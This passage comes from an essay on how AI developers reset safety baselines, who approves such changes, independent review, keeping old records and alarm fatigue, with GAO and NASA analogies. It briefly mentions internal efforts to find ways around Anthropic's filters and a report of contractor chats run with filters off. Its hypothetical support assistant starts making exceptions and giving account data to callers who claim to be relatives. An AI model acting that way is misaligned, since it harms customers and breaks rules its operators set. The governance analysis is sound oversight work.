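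Anthropic has a weaker rule for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't meet it. thezvi wants it to be much harder to change rules in response to a pending event, and thinks developers should sometimes follow a rule that now looks silly even when doing so has real disadvantages. He also accepts that if nobody could ever relax a rule, nobody would write a strict one.

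### Who approves the change?

Under GAO's guidance, the contractor asks for a new baseline and the government evaluates the request. AI developers mostly approve their own new baselines. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body within the company. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence on each model's risks and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

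Outside reviewers can criticise these decisions but can't block them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to issues the two had discussed. For the August report, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

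Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report omits information an independent researcher would need. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed that threshold, so the November announcement may not have made review compulsory for any released model. The Trust can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

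A reviewer's independence depends on who pays them and for what. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants warned against an organisation selling services to a developer and later auditing it. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and recommends against those whose income depends entirely on such companies. Johnson reports that Anthropic has now given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. That access should help them find problems, but people who work inside a company every day may become reluctant to embarrass it.

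The support company could ask one of its large customers to approve any new baseline. A customer whose data is at risk has little reason to accept a lower target, though it might block a change that would help everyone else.

### Keeping the old record

Publishing the old series beside the new one lets outsiders check whether a reset makes the developer look better. METR does this for its time horizons. It also published both the original and updated versions of its February review, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

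Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal from February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to develop an internal method that could find ways around the company's filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Readers can still compare the result with the original goal, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

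Old conclusions sometimes need correcting as well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It has since raised its assessment of February's risk from very low to low. A company should keep both assessments, because someone who had only the corrected one would not know that the first had missed something.

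Some rules should be harder to reset than others. The support company might let itself revise its refusal targets, but not its ban on giving account data to unverified callers. Even this ban could turn out to be wrong, for instance if a court orders the company to hand over records. A sensible compromise is to require outside approval and a waiting period for any change to the ban, and to rule out changes prompted by a version that has just broken it. The company could still improve how it tests for violations without changing the ban.

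### Alarms that people stop answering

Strict rules against resetting are also risky, because they can leave a baseline so out of date that every measurement departs from it and staff may learn to ignore the warnings. GAO similarly notes that very large variances in a project can hide newer problems that managers could still fix.

Suppose version 2 scores 93% on the old test only because it now sends statements to verified customers, which the test counts as failures. The company's alarm goes off whenever the score is below 95%, so it goes off after every test. Engineers check the first few alarms, find the same harmless cause each time, and stop checking. Then the assistant's memory leads it to make exceptions for callers who claim to be relatives, and the score falls to 90%. The alarm goes off as it did before. On a corrected test, the score would have fallen from 97% to 94% and set off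 the alarm for the first time.

The company can avoid this by using two baselines. Engineers would set their alarms using the corrected one, while the company continued to report results against the one it had promised to customers. It would have to publish both, and NASA's Space Launch System shows why. NASA had committed to a first flight by November 2018, at a cost of $9.7 billion, but its contractors measured their progress against an internal goal of December 2017, and GAO found that the programme reported this data only against the internal date. Although the internal goal was stricter than the public one, Congress couldn't easily tell from the data whether NASA would keep its promise.
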